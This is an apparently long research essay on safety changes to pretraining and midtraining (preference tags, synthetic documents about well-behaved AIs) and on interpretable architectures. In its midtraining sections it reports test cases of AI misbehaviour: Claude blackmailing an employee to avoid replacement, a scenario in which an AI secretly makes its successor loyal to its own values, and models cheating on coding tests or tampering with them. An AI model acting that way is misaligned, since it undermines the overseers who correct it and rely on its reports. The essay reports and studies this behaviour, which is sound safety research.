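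Test results don't settle the matter either. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that model family, describes prompting the models with the openings of more than 700,000 training documents to see whether they would recite the rest. Google found no personal information in the recited text. Korbak's experiment on personal data aimed for a similar result, but removing duplicates and filtering could also have produced Google's, and the report doesn't compare Gemini with an untagged version.

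No other leading developer is known to have disclosed using preference tags in a flagship model, and Reflection doesn't mention them in its description of Beam's safety training. Lack of awareness can't be the reason at Anthropic, because Ethan Perez, who co-wrote the 2023 paper with Korbak, also co-authored Anthropic's 2025 experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge.

### Why other developers have held back

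#### The cost of labelling

Labelling trillions of tokens sounds expensive, but this is the weakest of the possible reasons. Reading a token takes a classifier about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6, so

labelling cost ÷ training cost ≈ classifier parameters ÷ (3 × model parameters)

This ratio is a third in Korbak's toxicity experiment, where the classifier was the same size as the model, and about 12% for Li's 1.7-billion-parameter models. With the same classifier and a model like Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters, it would be less than 1%. The figure would be higher if the classifier had to read long instructions with every segment. Korbak and colleagues make the same general point and add that developers could compress the classifier or run it with very low-precision numbers.

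Training on the tags may cost more than the labelling. If an average sentence has 20 tokens, adding a one-token tag to each makes the training text 5% longer, which would add about $15 million to the $300 million flagship run imagined earlier. Tagging only a twentieth of the text, as a developer following PaLM 2's approach might, would cut the added cost to $750,000.

The choice of classifier matters more as the labels become more detailed. *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), a note for the open-data group LAION, proposed giving each document descriptive tags and a short summary. The team's labelling model was fine-tuned from one with 20 billion parameters, so it would cost over ten times as much to run as Li's classifier. Rallio accepts that this is expensive, but points out that anyone can reuse the labels for later models.

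#### Preferences that change

A developer that pretrains on preference labels has to choose its preferences, classifier and threshold before the run starts. If it later decides that the classifier was too harsh on medical text, the model has already learned from trillions of tokens that the classifier labeled. If the developer had applied its preferences in post-training instead, it could correct the mistake in the next update.

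Tags let developers change some of a model's behaviour after training, because they choose which tags to use when the model writes. Rallio gives an example in which different tags make the same base model act as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one, without any training on conversations. A model with separate tags for insults, violence and sexual content could follow a new policy on any of them straight away, but not a policy on something that nobody had labelled.

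The preferences that now worry developers are often of that second kind. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to carry on without checking with the user. A classifier can tell whether a sentence is an insult, but it can't tell from one sentence on a web page whether an AI agent should have stopped to ask permission, and most pretraining text contains no agents.

In the online discussion that followed the 2023 paper, one participant suggested that a developer could get around the problem by first testing its labels in fine-tuning an existing model, revising them until they worked, and only then using them in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since conditional training also worked well in fine-tuning, though less well than in pretraining. LAION's models are an example of such a prototype. Despite the title of Rallio's note, his team fine-tuned existing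 open models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 2 million tagged examples each, rather than pretraining from scratch.

Prototyping would catch a bad threshold or a biased classifier before the developer paid for a large run. But a successful prototype weakens the case for using the labels in pretraining. If fine-tuning with them already gives good behaviour, the safety team has to show that pretraining with them adds enough to justify changing the flagship model's recipe.

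#### A problem that post-training mostly solved

The extra benefit is mainly protection against attacks, because post-training already handles ordinary requests quite well. All of the models in Li's main experiment refused nearly every plain harmful request, however they were pretrained. Reducing toxicity, which got the most attention in 2023, is now an especially weak reason to use preference labels in pretraining, because chatbots rarely insult people who ask normal questions and developers can filter out much of the remaining toxic output.

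Tags also add a risk, because a model that learns from toxic text after a tag marking it as bad can produce such text on request. Korbak's team said in the online discussion that its models did tend to write toxic text after that tag. A developer that keeps its weights private can stop users from entering the tag. If the weights are public, the developer could delete the tag before release, but an attacker might recover its effect through fine-tuning. Conditional training also can't replace filtering for weapons knowledge, because it deliberately leaves that knowledge in the model.

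#### Small experiments

The largest obstacle may be that nobody outside the big developers knows how the method behaves in a large model. The runs in Korbak's 2023 paper used roughly a 200-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Li's main models used about 1 × 10²¹ FLOP each, 400 times as much as Korbak's but a 500,000th of Grok 4's. Neither Li's main models nor the models that Tice's team trained went through a long reinforcement learning run.

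Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is easy to implement and reduces general ability only slightly. Conditional training meets that standard fairly well, since it needs new tokens and a labelling step but not a new optimiser or network. SafeLM's tags meet it less well because they also change how the model selects words for every user.

An academic group with a modest grant could afford a fair test. Training two models of the size Tice's team trained, one with tags on part of the data and one without, would take about 40,000 H100-hours and cost $80,000. To answer the main objections, the researchers would need to grade both models with a classifier that had not labelled the training data, and put both through the same reinforcement learning. Google could probably answer the question from its own records if it has ever compared a tagged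 Gemini with an untagged one.

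## Moving the method to the end of pretraining

A developer can try preference labels, or any other change to the training text, in midtraining instead of waiting for a new flagship run. The base model already exists, so engineers only need to train a copy of it a little longer on different text. Safety researchers have mostly used this stage to train models on machine-written documents about AI systems that behave well, hoping the models will come to act the same way. Anthropic now trains Claude on such documents.

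### Why developers accept late changes more easily

Many developers already use midtraining to improve capabilities. Microsoft AI (2026) describes using it to give MAI-Thinking-1 more science, mathematics and code before reinforcement learning. A safety team can add documents at this stage just by changing the mixture of text, which its colleagues can train on with their existing software.

The extra training costs very little. If the $300 million flagship run imagined earlier covered 10 trillion tokens, each million tokens would cost about $30. Adding 340 million tokens of safety documents, the amount OpenAI used in one experiment, would cost about $10,000. If the resulting model were worse, the engineers could delete it and go back to the saved base model.

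The larger expense is repeating the post-training, which starts from the midtrained model and so has to be redone whenever the midtraining changes. For a model like Beam, post-training costs more than pretraining did. A developer could avoid most of the extra cost by waiting for a release that starts again from the base model anyway. The safety team might then wait a few months, compared with an average of 15 months for a change to pretraining under the earlier assumptions.

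OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, focuses on midtraining methods because they are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". Leading developers rarely state so directly that the difficulty of testing a safety method affects which methods their researchers study.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

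Web text is full of stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Tice and colleagues ran their experiments because they worried that if a model trained on this text learns it is an AI assistant, it might predict that it will do the same.

To measure this, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on AI safety blog posts, podcast transcripts and a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which would help an AI that wanted power, resources or its own survival. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to follow the specification. The team asked every question in eight formats to reduce the effect of wording and answer order.

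Other language models then wrote documents about AIs in similar situations, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In the positive documents, the AI chooses the aligned action, often after considering the harmful one, and the text explains why. The team generated these documents only for the 2,671 questions that came from articles and podcasts. It held back the 1,503 textbook questions to test whether the effect would carry over to them.

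The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The added documents made up about 1% of the training tokens.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI. It is also easier to adopt, because a developer can train an existing base model on the added documents, while the filter, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, has to run before pretraining.

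After post-training, when the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may be easier to correct if it has a clear idea of the bad behaviour.

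#### How late the documents can arrive

The team tried adding the positive documents throughout training, only in midtraining (the last 9%), or in a short extra stage after midtraining. The extra stage used 1 billion tokens, half from new documents and half repeated from midtraining. For base models, documents added later had a larger effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, suggests this may be because a model remembers best what it learned last.

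After post-training, the model trained on the documents throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them in the extra stage. The second model was trained on about a tenth as many documents. Scaling down from the 20,000 chip-hours of a full run, its extra stage would have taken about 36 chip-hours, or less than $100 of compute. Writing the documents costs extra, but a research group could try dozens of versions for the price of one pretraining run.

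The late versions also lost less ability on average. Across the seven capability benchmarks, the average score fell from 49% to 47% when the documents came late, and to 45% when they were present throughout. On ARC-Easy, the late versions lost 2 points and the others lost 11, but on a broad test of knowledge the late versions lost 6 points and the others lost 2. Some of this may be noise, because the team could not afford to repeat its runs with different random seeds.

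The team acknowledges that its models could not handle long tasks with tools, where developers now worry most about misbehaviour.

### The case for starting earlier

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point of a different set of methods in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They used the harmful text that Maini's group had rewritten or turned into examples of refusal for SafeLM, with tags in some versions. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing the safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until that point the models trained only on text that a filter had judged safe, and one comparison model trained on only that kind of text throughout.

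With ordinary text generation, the safest base models were those that started the method after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The model that saw only safe text was the least safe, which is further evidence that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. After the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, starting early seemed to help more. The researchers favour starting at 0% or 20% when they describe that test, but give 20% to 60% in their general conclusion.

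Starting at 0% of pretraining worked best when the models used SafeBeam, the procedure that steers away from text likely to bring up a harm tag. The model apparently needs long practice with the tags to use them well this way. Starting early also made it easier to separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal signals. It did no obvious damage to ability, with average benchmark scores of 37.2% for a start at 0% and 35.6% for a start at 60%.

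None of this tests midtraining as developers practise it, because even the latest start left 240 billion tokens of training. A developer copying that schedule from a saved checkpoint would have to repeat 40% of the run, which would cost $120 million for a $300 million flagship model. The first 60% would also have to be trained on filtered text, which probably isn't true of an existing base model. The study's advice is useful to someone planning a new run, so it faces the same barriers as other changes to pretraining.

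### What Anthropic did with Claude

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes an experiment and a change to its products. Its researchers had traced Claude's misbehaviour in tests of ethical dilemmas largely to the pretrained model. They suspected that Claude treated such a test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. One clue was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its safety training may have been tied to the Claude character.

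They responded by training on machine-written documents, a method known as synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Others were plainly fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories narrated the AI's reasoning, including how it stayed calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories were specifically about blackmail.

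In one of the researchers' tests, Claude works as an email agent, learns that it will be replaced, and has the chance to blackmail an employee to prevent it. Training on a large set of constitution documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misbehaviour in this and similar tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

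Anthropic also found that documents taught Claude facts about its constitution better than conversations containing the same information. The researchers think this is because a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a conversation may teach it only that the assistant makes up answers on the subject. They say they don't fully understand the result.

To see whether the effect would last, the team ran reinforcement learning on versions of a smaller Claude model that had and hadn't been trained on the documents. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the team used only environments that reward harmlessness, which push a model in the same direction as the documents. A flagship model also trains heavily on code and other tasks that reward success, and this experiment doesn't show how that training would affect the advantage.

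Anthropic says it has applied the techniques it describes to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It lists SDF as the first of three steps in aligning Claude, before supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the misalignment tests, but it went through all three steps, so the score can't be attributed to SDF alone. Anthropic's account is much better evidence of adoption than Google's brief references to conditional pre-training, because Anthropic describes the method, the reason for it and the models that received it.

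#### Whether this counts as pretraining

Not everyone accepts that Anthropic has adopted a pretraining method. After one writer welcomed the news as a success for the idea, a reader objected online that Anthropic, unlike Korbak's and Maini's groups, had not changed how it trained the base model. Another participant replied that the boundary depends on details such as the number of documents and the learning rate, and suggested calling Claude "alignment midtrained".

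I think the objection is right about the schedule. Anthropic used the pretraining objective and pretraining-style text, but it could do so on finished base models. Most of its experiments continued the training of Sonnet 4 or Haiku 4.5, or of their base models. The alignment researchers did not have to ask anyone to put an untested method into a flagship run.

### OpenAI's less encouraging test

OpenAI's researchers trained the base of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice's team had released. They trained a second copy on the documents about misbehaving AIs and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of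 the documents.

On the questions written by Tice's team, the model with good examples was the most aligned and the one with bad examples the least, as expected. The differences were smaller than Tice's team had found, and all three models scored much higher than that team's models.

That order disappeared in more realistic tests. In ordinary chat tests, including one with prompts likely to draw deceptive answers, the model trained on examples of good AIs and the one trained on examples of bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both matched or beat the untouched model. The model trained on examples of bad AIs behaved best on one benchmark. In agentic tests, some of which gave models impossible coding problems to see whether they would cheat, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

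OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI alignment, good or bad, may draw the model's attention to the subject and help it learn good behaviour later. This resembles the odd result in Tice's experiment. OpenAI also warns that such documents may make a model better at recognising when it is being tested.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Tice and colleagues | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
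| Text added | Scenarios about AIs in general | Claude's constitution, stories about good AIs | The scenarios from Tice's team |
| Training afterwards | Conversations and preference pairs, some on safety | Conversations, then harmlessness reinforcement learning in one experiment | Reasoning and coding, with no safety training |
| Main test | Two-option questions | Blackmail and similar agentic scenarios | Questions, chat and agentic tasks |
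| Result | Large effect | Large effect | Effect only close to the documents |

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement, although OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may have been too few. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used only 41 million tokens on models with 32 billion parameters and got a large effect in agentic tests. The documents explained a model specification, which is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Combined with fine-tuning on conversations that followed the specification, they cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to these reductions.

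A toy experiment from the same work shows why the combination might matter. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations expressing cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

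If documents mainly affect how a model interprets its later training, OpenAI's test was unlikely to show much effect, because the lessons in mathematics and code that followed don't call for any particular view of how an AI should treat people. Anthropic followed its documents with conversations and rewards that agreed with them. On this reading, the disagreement is less about whether midtraining works than about how the developer trains the model afterward.

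#### What happens when later training conflicts

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in an invented shipping world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of documents in the main experiment.

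The team then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew. In new cases where they conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time. As Li's group had found, the documents affected how the model generalized from ambiguous training. But when the team changed just 164 of the assignments, or 2%, so that the correct answer was the cheapest crew even though choosing it broke the charter, the model followed the charter in only 13% of the new cases.

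That model discussed and endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as often as before, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have seen nothing wrong.

The documents only partly taught the models to follow rules that were absent from the fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, and a 27-billion-parameter model improved from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed examples of AIs obeying the rules and left only descriptions. This is a serious weakness, since the point of teaching principles is to cover situations no one has thought to demonstrate.

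Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In one model, the version that had read about the charter and the one that had not differed by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When allowed to reason first, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

The invented world is simple, and the team ran most of its experiments only once. Baines and colleagues also expect that frontier developers have better methods than the public ones they copied. Even so, small amounts of conflicting data are hard to avoid in a flagship model's post-training. If a few coding tasks reward a model for tampering with the tests, they train behavior that contradicts its documents. Anthropic says its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

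### What developers have found since May

Google DeepMind tried the approach on Gemini 3 Flash and reported the results in June 2026 in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. Fine-tuning on conversations improved scores on every alignment test. Midtraining improved scores on most of them, often adding to the gain from the conversations. The finished models showed no significant loss of ability.

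But getting there took many weeks of full-time work, and the early attempts often severely damaged the model. The team thinks starting from the pretrained model helped, because adding documents to a model that had already been through post-training could make it forget how to use tools. This also made the results harder to interpret, since a model that can't use a tool looks much like one that refuses to misuse it.

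The documents needed a lot of care. Early ones kept repeating a story in which a character criticises Gemini, then realises it was right all along. The researchers had a language model search for such patterns and rewrote the data to avoid them. They also warn that a model shown too many cases of "if X, then Y" may learn to do Y even without X. In the conversation data, examples of Gemini asking for clarification once taught it to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

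A calculation based on chip-hours leaves out these skilled labour costs, but they are still much easier to bear than a failed flagship run. Google DeepMind doesn't say in its account whether any released Gemini model uses the method.

A newer variant has had mixed results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and wrote documents explaining that AIs may misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by the token, but behave normally elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with the token present and tested it without the token. The aim was to let a model learn what is useful in flawed training data without picking up the bad habits, much as conditional training keeps bad text under a tag.

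In a 120-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful advice from 49% of answers to 21%. The benefit did not reliably appear in models of 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and prompts that resembled the quarantine mode could bring the bad behaviour back. The simpler method of telling the model during fine-tuning that it is deliberately giving dangerous advice did better and requires no midtraining.

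Post-training is generally a strong alternative to changing pretraining. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI mixed a small share of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty and fairness into its reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. Nobody has published a direct comparison with Anthropic's documents, but a safety team that can get such gains in post-training has less need to change the base model.

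Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice's study, says that frontier developers now use similar techniques in production, citing Anthropic as its example. It also says that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model goes through production post-training, and it now studies these methods together with post-training.

### What midtraining cannot replace

Midtraining can give a model new expectations, but it does little to remove what the model has learned. If a base model was trained on thousands of papers about dangerous pathogens, midtraining on documents about responsible AIs may make it less willing to explain those pathogens, but the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer who wants to keep that knowledge out of the model has to filter the text before pretraining begins.

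The same limit applies when a developer releases the weights. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples were enough to override 190 million tokens of documents, and anyone who downloads a model can write that many. Filtering can also be undone, but for O'Brien's biology filter that would take far more text.

A developer also cannot use midtraining to change a finished network's architecture, so a method that needs a different one still has to wait for the next pretraining run.

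## Architectures designed to be easier to interpret

Interpretability researchers look inside a model's network to try to work out how it produces its answers. If they succeeded, developers could check whether a model was deceiving users without relying on what it writes. Some researchers want to make interpretability easier by changing the network's architecture.

### Why one neuron has many meanings

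Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that move information between tokens and feed-forward layers that process each token separately. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token. The obvious way to interpret the network is to find out what makes each neuron activate.

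Some neurons can be interpreted individually, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. It explains such neurons with the superposition hypothesis. The world has far more features worth representing than a layer has neurons, and most features are absent from any given text. A network can therefore store each feature as a pattern across several neurons and let the patterns overlap. Overlapping features interfere when they appear together, but the network still represents more features than it could with one neuron for each.

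If the hypothesis is right, a developer who forces every neuron to have a single meaning gives up some of the model's ability.

### Making neurons compete

Anthropic's researchers tried to discourage overlap by changing the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. The usual formula treats every neuron separately. Theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

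SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to the layer's neurons, and softmax converts it into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs taking most of the total. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the outputs are almost the same. If the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 1, each output is a quarter. A feature held in one neuron passes through almost intact, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This creates pressure during training to put features in single neurons.

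On its own, the change made neurons much easier to understand, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a normalisation layer after the new function recovered the performance, so that models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To measure interpretability, the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron and decided within a minute or two whether one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design each came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share that seemed interpretable rose from about 35% to 60%.

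In the 50-billion-parameter model, the share of interpretable neurons rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons to 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

The extra normalisation also undoes part of the benefit, because it rescales a layer's signals to a standard size and can enlarge the spread-out patterns that the activation function has just shrunk. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with those words. Someone who looked only at the strong activations could believe they understood the layer while missing features that the model needs. For the same reason, the team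 has since become more pessimistic about its two-minute test.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Nicholas Joseph, who led its pretraining, co-wrote "Softmax Linear Units" (SoLU), so they knew early on about both the case for such designs and the commercial objection. The paper argues that asking companies to spend millions of dollars more for an equally good model would be a "tough sell", even with dramatic gains in interpretability. Anthropic does not appear to have announced that any Claude model uses SoLU.

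### Adding a readable layer to an ordinary network

Some designs leave most of the transformer alone and change how it turns its calculations into a prediction. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, gave every token in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors", lists of numbers that stay the same wherever the token appears. A transformer reads the text and decides how much weight each sense vector should get:

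o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij × C(x_j)_ℓ

In this formula, C(x_j)_ℓ is sense vector ℓ of the token at position j, α_ℓij is its weight, and o_i is the sum the model uses to predict the token after position i. Researchers can see which words a sense vector makes more likely. For "science", one sense vector raises the probability of words such as "replication", and another raises that of "settled".

Because the vectors are fixed, one edit applies everywhere. When the team replaced the association with Apple in the vectors for "MacBook" with one for HP, the model wrote about HP's MacBook. In a narrow test of gender bias, the team compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a profession and found that the more likely pronoun was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Turning off one sense vector reduced this ratio to 2.88, and reducing that vector's weight by the best amount for each profession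 lowered it to 2.16. Removing a gender direction from an ordinary transformer's word vectors reduced its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

The vectors also did well on tests of how closely a model's judgements of word similarity match people's. But 124 million of the largest model's 170 million parameters belonged to the transformer that sets the weights, and that transformer is as hard to interpret as any other. A researcher can see which sense of "nurse" the model used, but not why.

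Concept-bottleneck models use a similar idea with labels that people can recognise. The best-developed example is Steerling-8B, which the start-up Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to matters of style. The model learns to recognise these concepts, and a module just before the output adds up their effects:

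score for token y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. Suppose the word "goal" gets a score of 6, of which 3.5 comes from a sports concept, 1.5 from an Italy concept and 1 from the remainder. If an engineer turns off the sports concept, the score falls by exactly 3.5. The company trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, and says users can also trace an output to parts of the prompt and to similar training text.

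A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions. The sum above partly answers this, because every concept's contribution changes the score. The labels are easier to doubt, since Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a variable labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. They also don't claim to explain the whole network, and the concept module contains only 4% of its parameters. An engineer could learn that a "reassurance" concept produced an answer without knowing whether the model was trying to comfort the user or hide something.

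Guide Labs compared models with and without the concept module across a thousandfold range of compute. It reports that all its interpretability measures improved as models grew. Anthropic saw the opposite in its largest SoLU model, but the two groups measured different things, and Steerling has less than a sixth as many parameters as that model. Guide Labs' results are its own measurements, and they are harder for others to check because its release did not include the training code.

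### Removing almost all the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the most radical change. They trained models whose weights are nearly all zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

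The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss.

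The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron activates on any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model predicts next.

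Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. From this, the researchers predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Their test confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a failure is much better evidence of understanding than giving a neuron a plausible label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that researchers can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time.

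Each circuit that Gao's team explained by hand took a researcher about a day. The team couldn't scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, hundreds of times as many.

### What the designs cost

The table converts the reported penalties into extra compute, assuming a developer trains on the same amount of text and uses a larger model to make up any shortfall in performance. The last column applies these figures to the hypothetical $300 million flagship run described earlier.

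| Design | Tested up to | Reported cost | Approximate compute penalty | Extra cost on a flagship run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | Preliminary tests | Performs like a model 30% to 50% smaller | 1.4 to 2 | $130 million to $300 million |
| SoLU with extra normalisation | 50 billion parameters | Performs like a model 5% smaller to 5% larger | 0.95 to 1.05 | Between a $15 million saving and a $15 million cost |
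| Backpack | 170 million parameters | Matches a transformer with 124 million | 1.37 | $111 million |
| Concept module | 8 billion parameters | 4% of parameters, and a small effect on scaling | 1.04 for size alone, perhaps under 1.01 in a flagship | Under $3 million for size alone |
| Weight sparsity | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |

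The Backpack figure is only a rough guide because parameter counts leave out the computation needed to add up the vectors. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) reports a similar ratio, with a 134-million-parameter Backpack performing about as well as a 104-million-parameter transformer. The English Backpack also took longer to train and did worse than the transformer on a grammar test, but better at predicting words that depend on distant context. Hewitt's team didn't have the resources to train larger models, so nobody knows whether the penalty would grow or shrink.

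Guide Labs claims that interpretability adds a small, fixed overhead that doesn't grow with scale. It describes this overhead as a shift in the exponents for compute-optimal scaling, which normally tell a developer how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text. A shift in those exponents doesn't convert directly into a compute penalty. The interpretability module does take up a smaller share of larger models. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a Steerling-style design increased the parameter count of a tiny model by 44%, compared with 4% in Steerling itself.

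Madsen and colleagues also predicted Steerling's loss from smaller runs to within 0.11. If the loss were about 2, that error would correspond to almost a threefold difference in compute at the illustrative exponent of 0.05. Steerling learns by filling in masked words, so its loss isn't directly comparable with an ordinary model's, but the forecast is probably too imprecise to rule out a meaningful penalty.

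The company reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that the model is useful, but those models also had different data and training recipes. A pretraining team would want to compare Steerling with a model trained the same way without the concept module, to measure the module's effect.

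### Chips and software built for dense layers

The very large penalty for weight sparsity comes partly from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. When the nonzero weights are scattered unpredictably, the chip must either multiply many zeros or fetch each useful number separately. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying circuits but only about 60 trillion without them, so a program that doesn't use them loses about 94% of the chip's peak speed.

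Engineers could recover some of the lost speed. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, but this at most doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues also found faster ways of choosing which values to keep. They didn't use such shortcuts throughout training because that would have meant rewriting much of their software, and they gave priority to running experiments quickly. They argue that even a chip designed for sparse models would be slower than one designed for dense models, because it would need room for wiring to connect any weight to any arithmetic unit.

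SoLU needed much less engineering, but it still had to be adapted for large models. In a large model, the neurons of one layer are spread over several chips, and a softmax over all of them would force the chips to exchange data at every layer. Anthropic divided the neurons into groups so that each chip could calculate its own softmax. In informal tests, this had little effect on performance or interpretability. Every such adaptation adds code that few people outside the company have tested, and the bug that disrupted the GPT-4.5 run was in rarely used code.

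Developers also pay for an architecture's extra compute every time someone uses the model. If a company spent $1 billion a year serving a flagship model, a design that needed 1% more compute would add $10 million a year, compared with a one-time $3 million for training. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%, and a Backpack's sense vectors can be stored in advance and looked up. Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models, both to train and to run, and the inference teams that Joseph's group consults would object to far smaller increases.

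### Tools that work on finished models

Researchers can also study an ordinary model after training, which requires no work from the pretraining team. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Several of them had worked on SoLU the year before. Anthropic later applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for subjects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If a dictionary turns out badly, researchers can train another without retraining the model.

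Arora and Wu (2026) report that researchers can describe an ordinary model's circuits about as compactly with its neurons as with sparse autoencoders. This challenges the premise that ordinary neurons are a poor starting point for interpretability. If the finding holds, developers have less reason to adopt architectures designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

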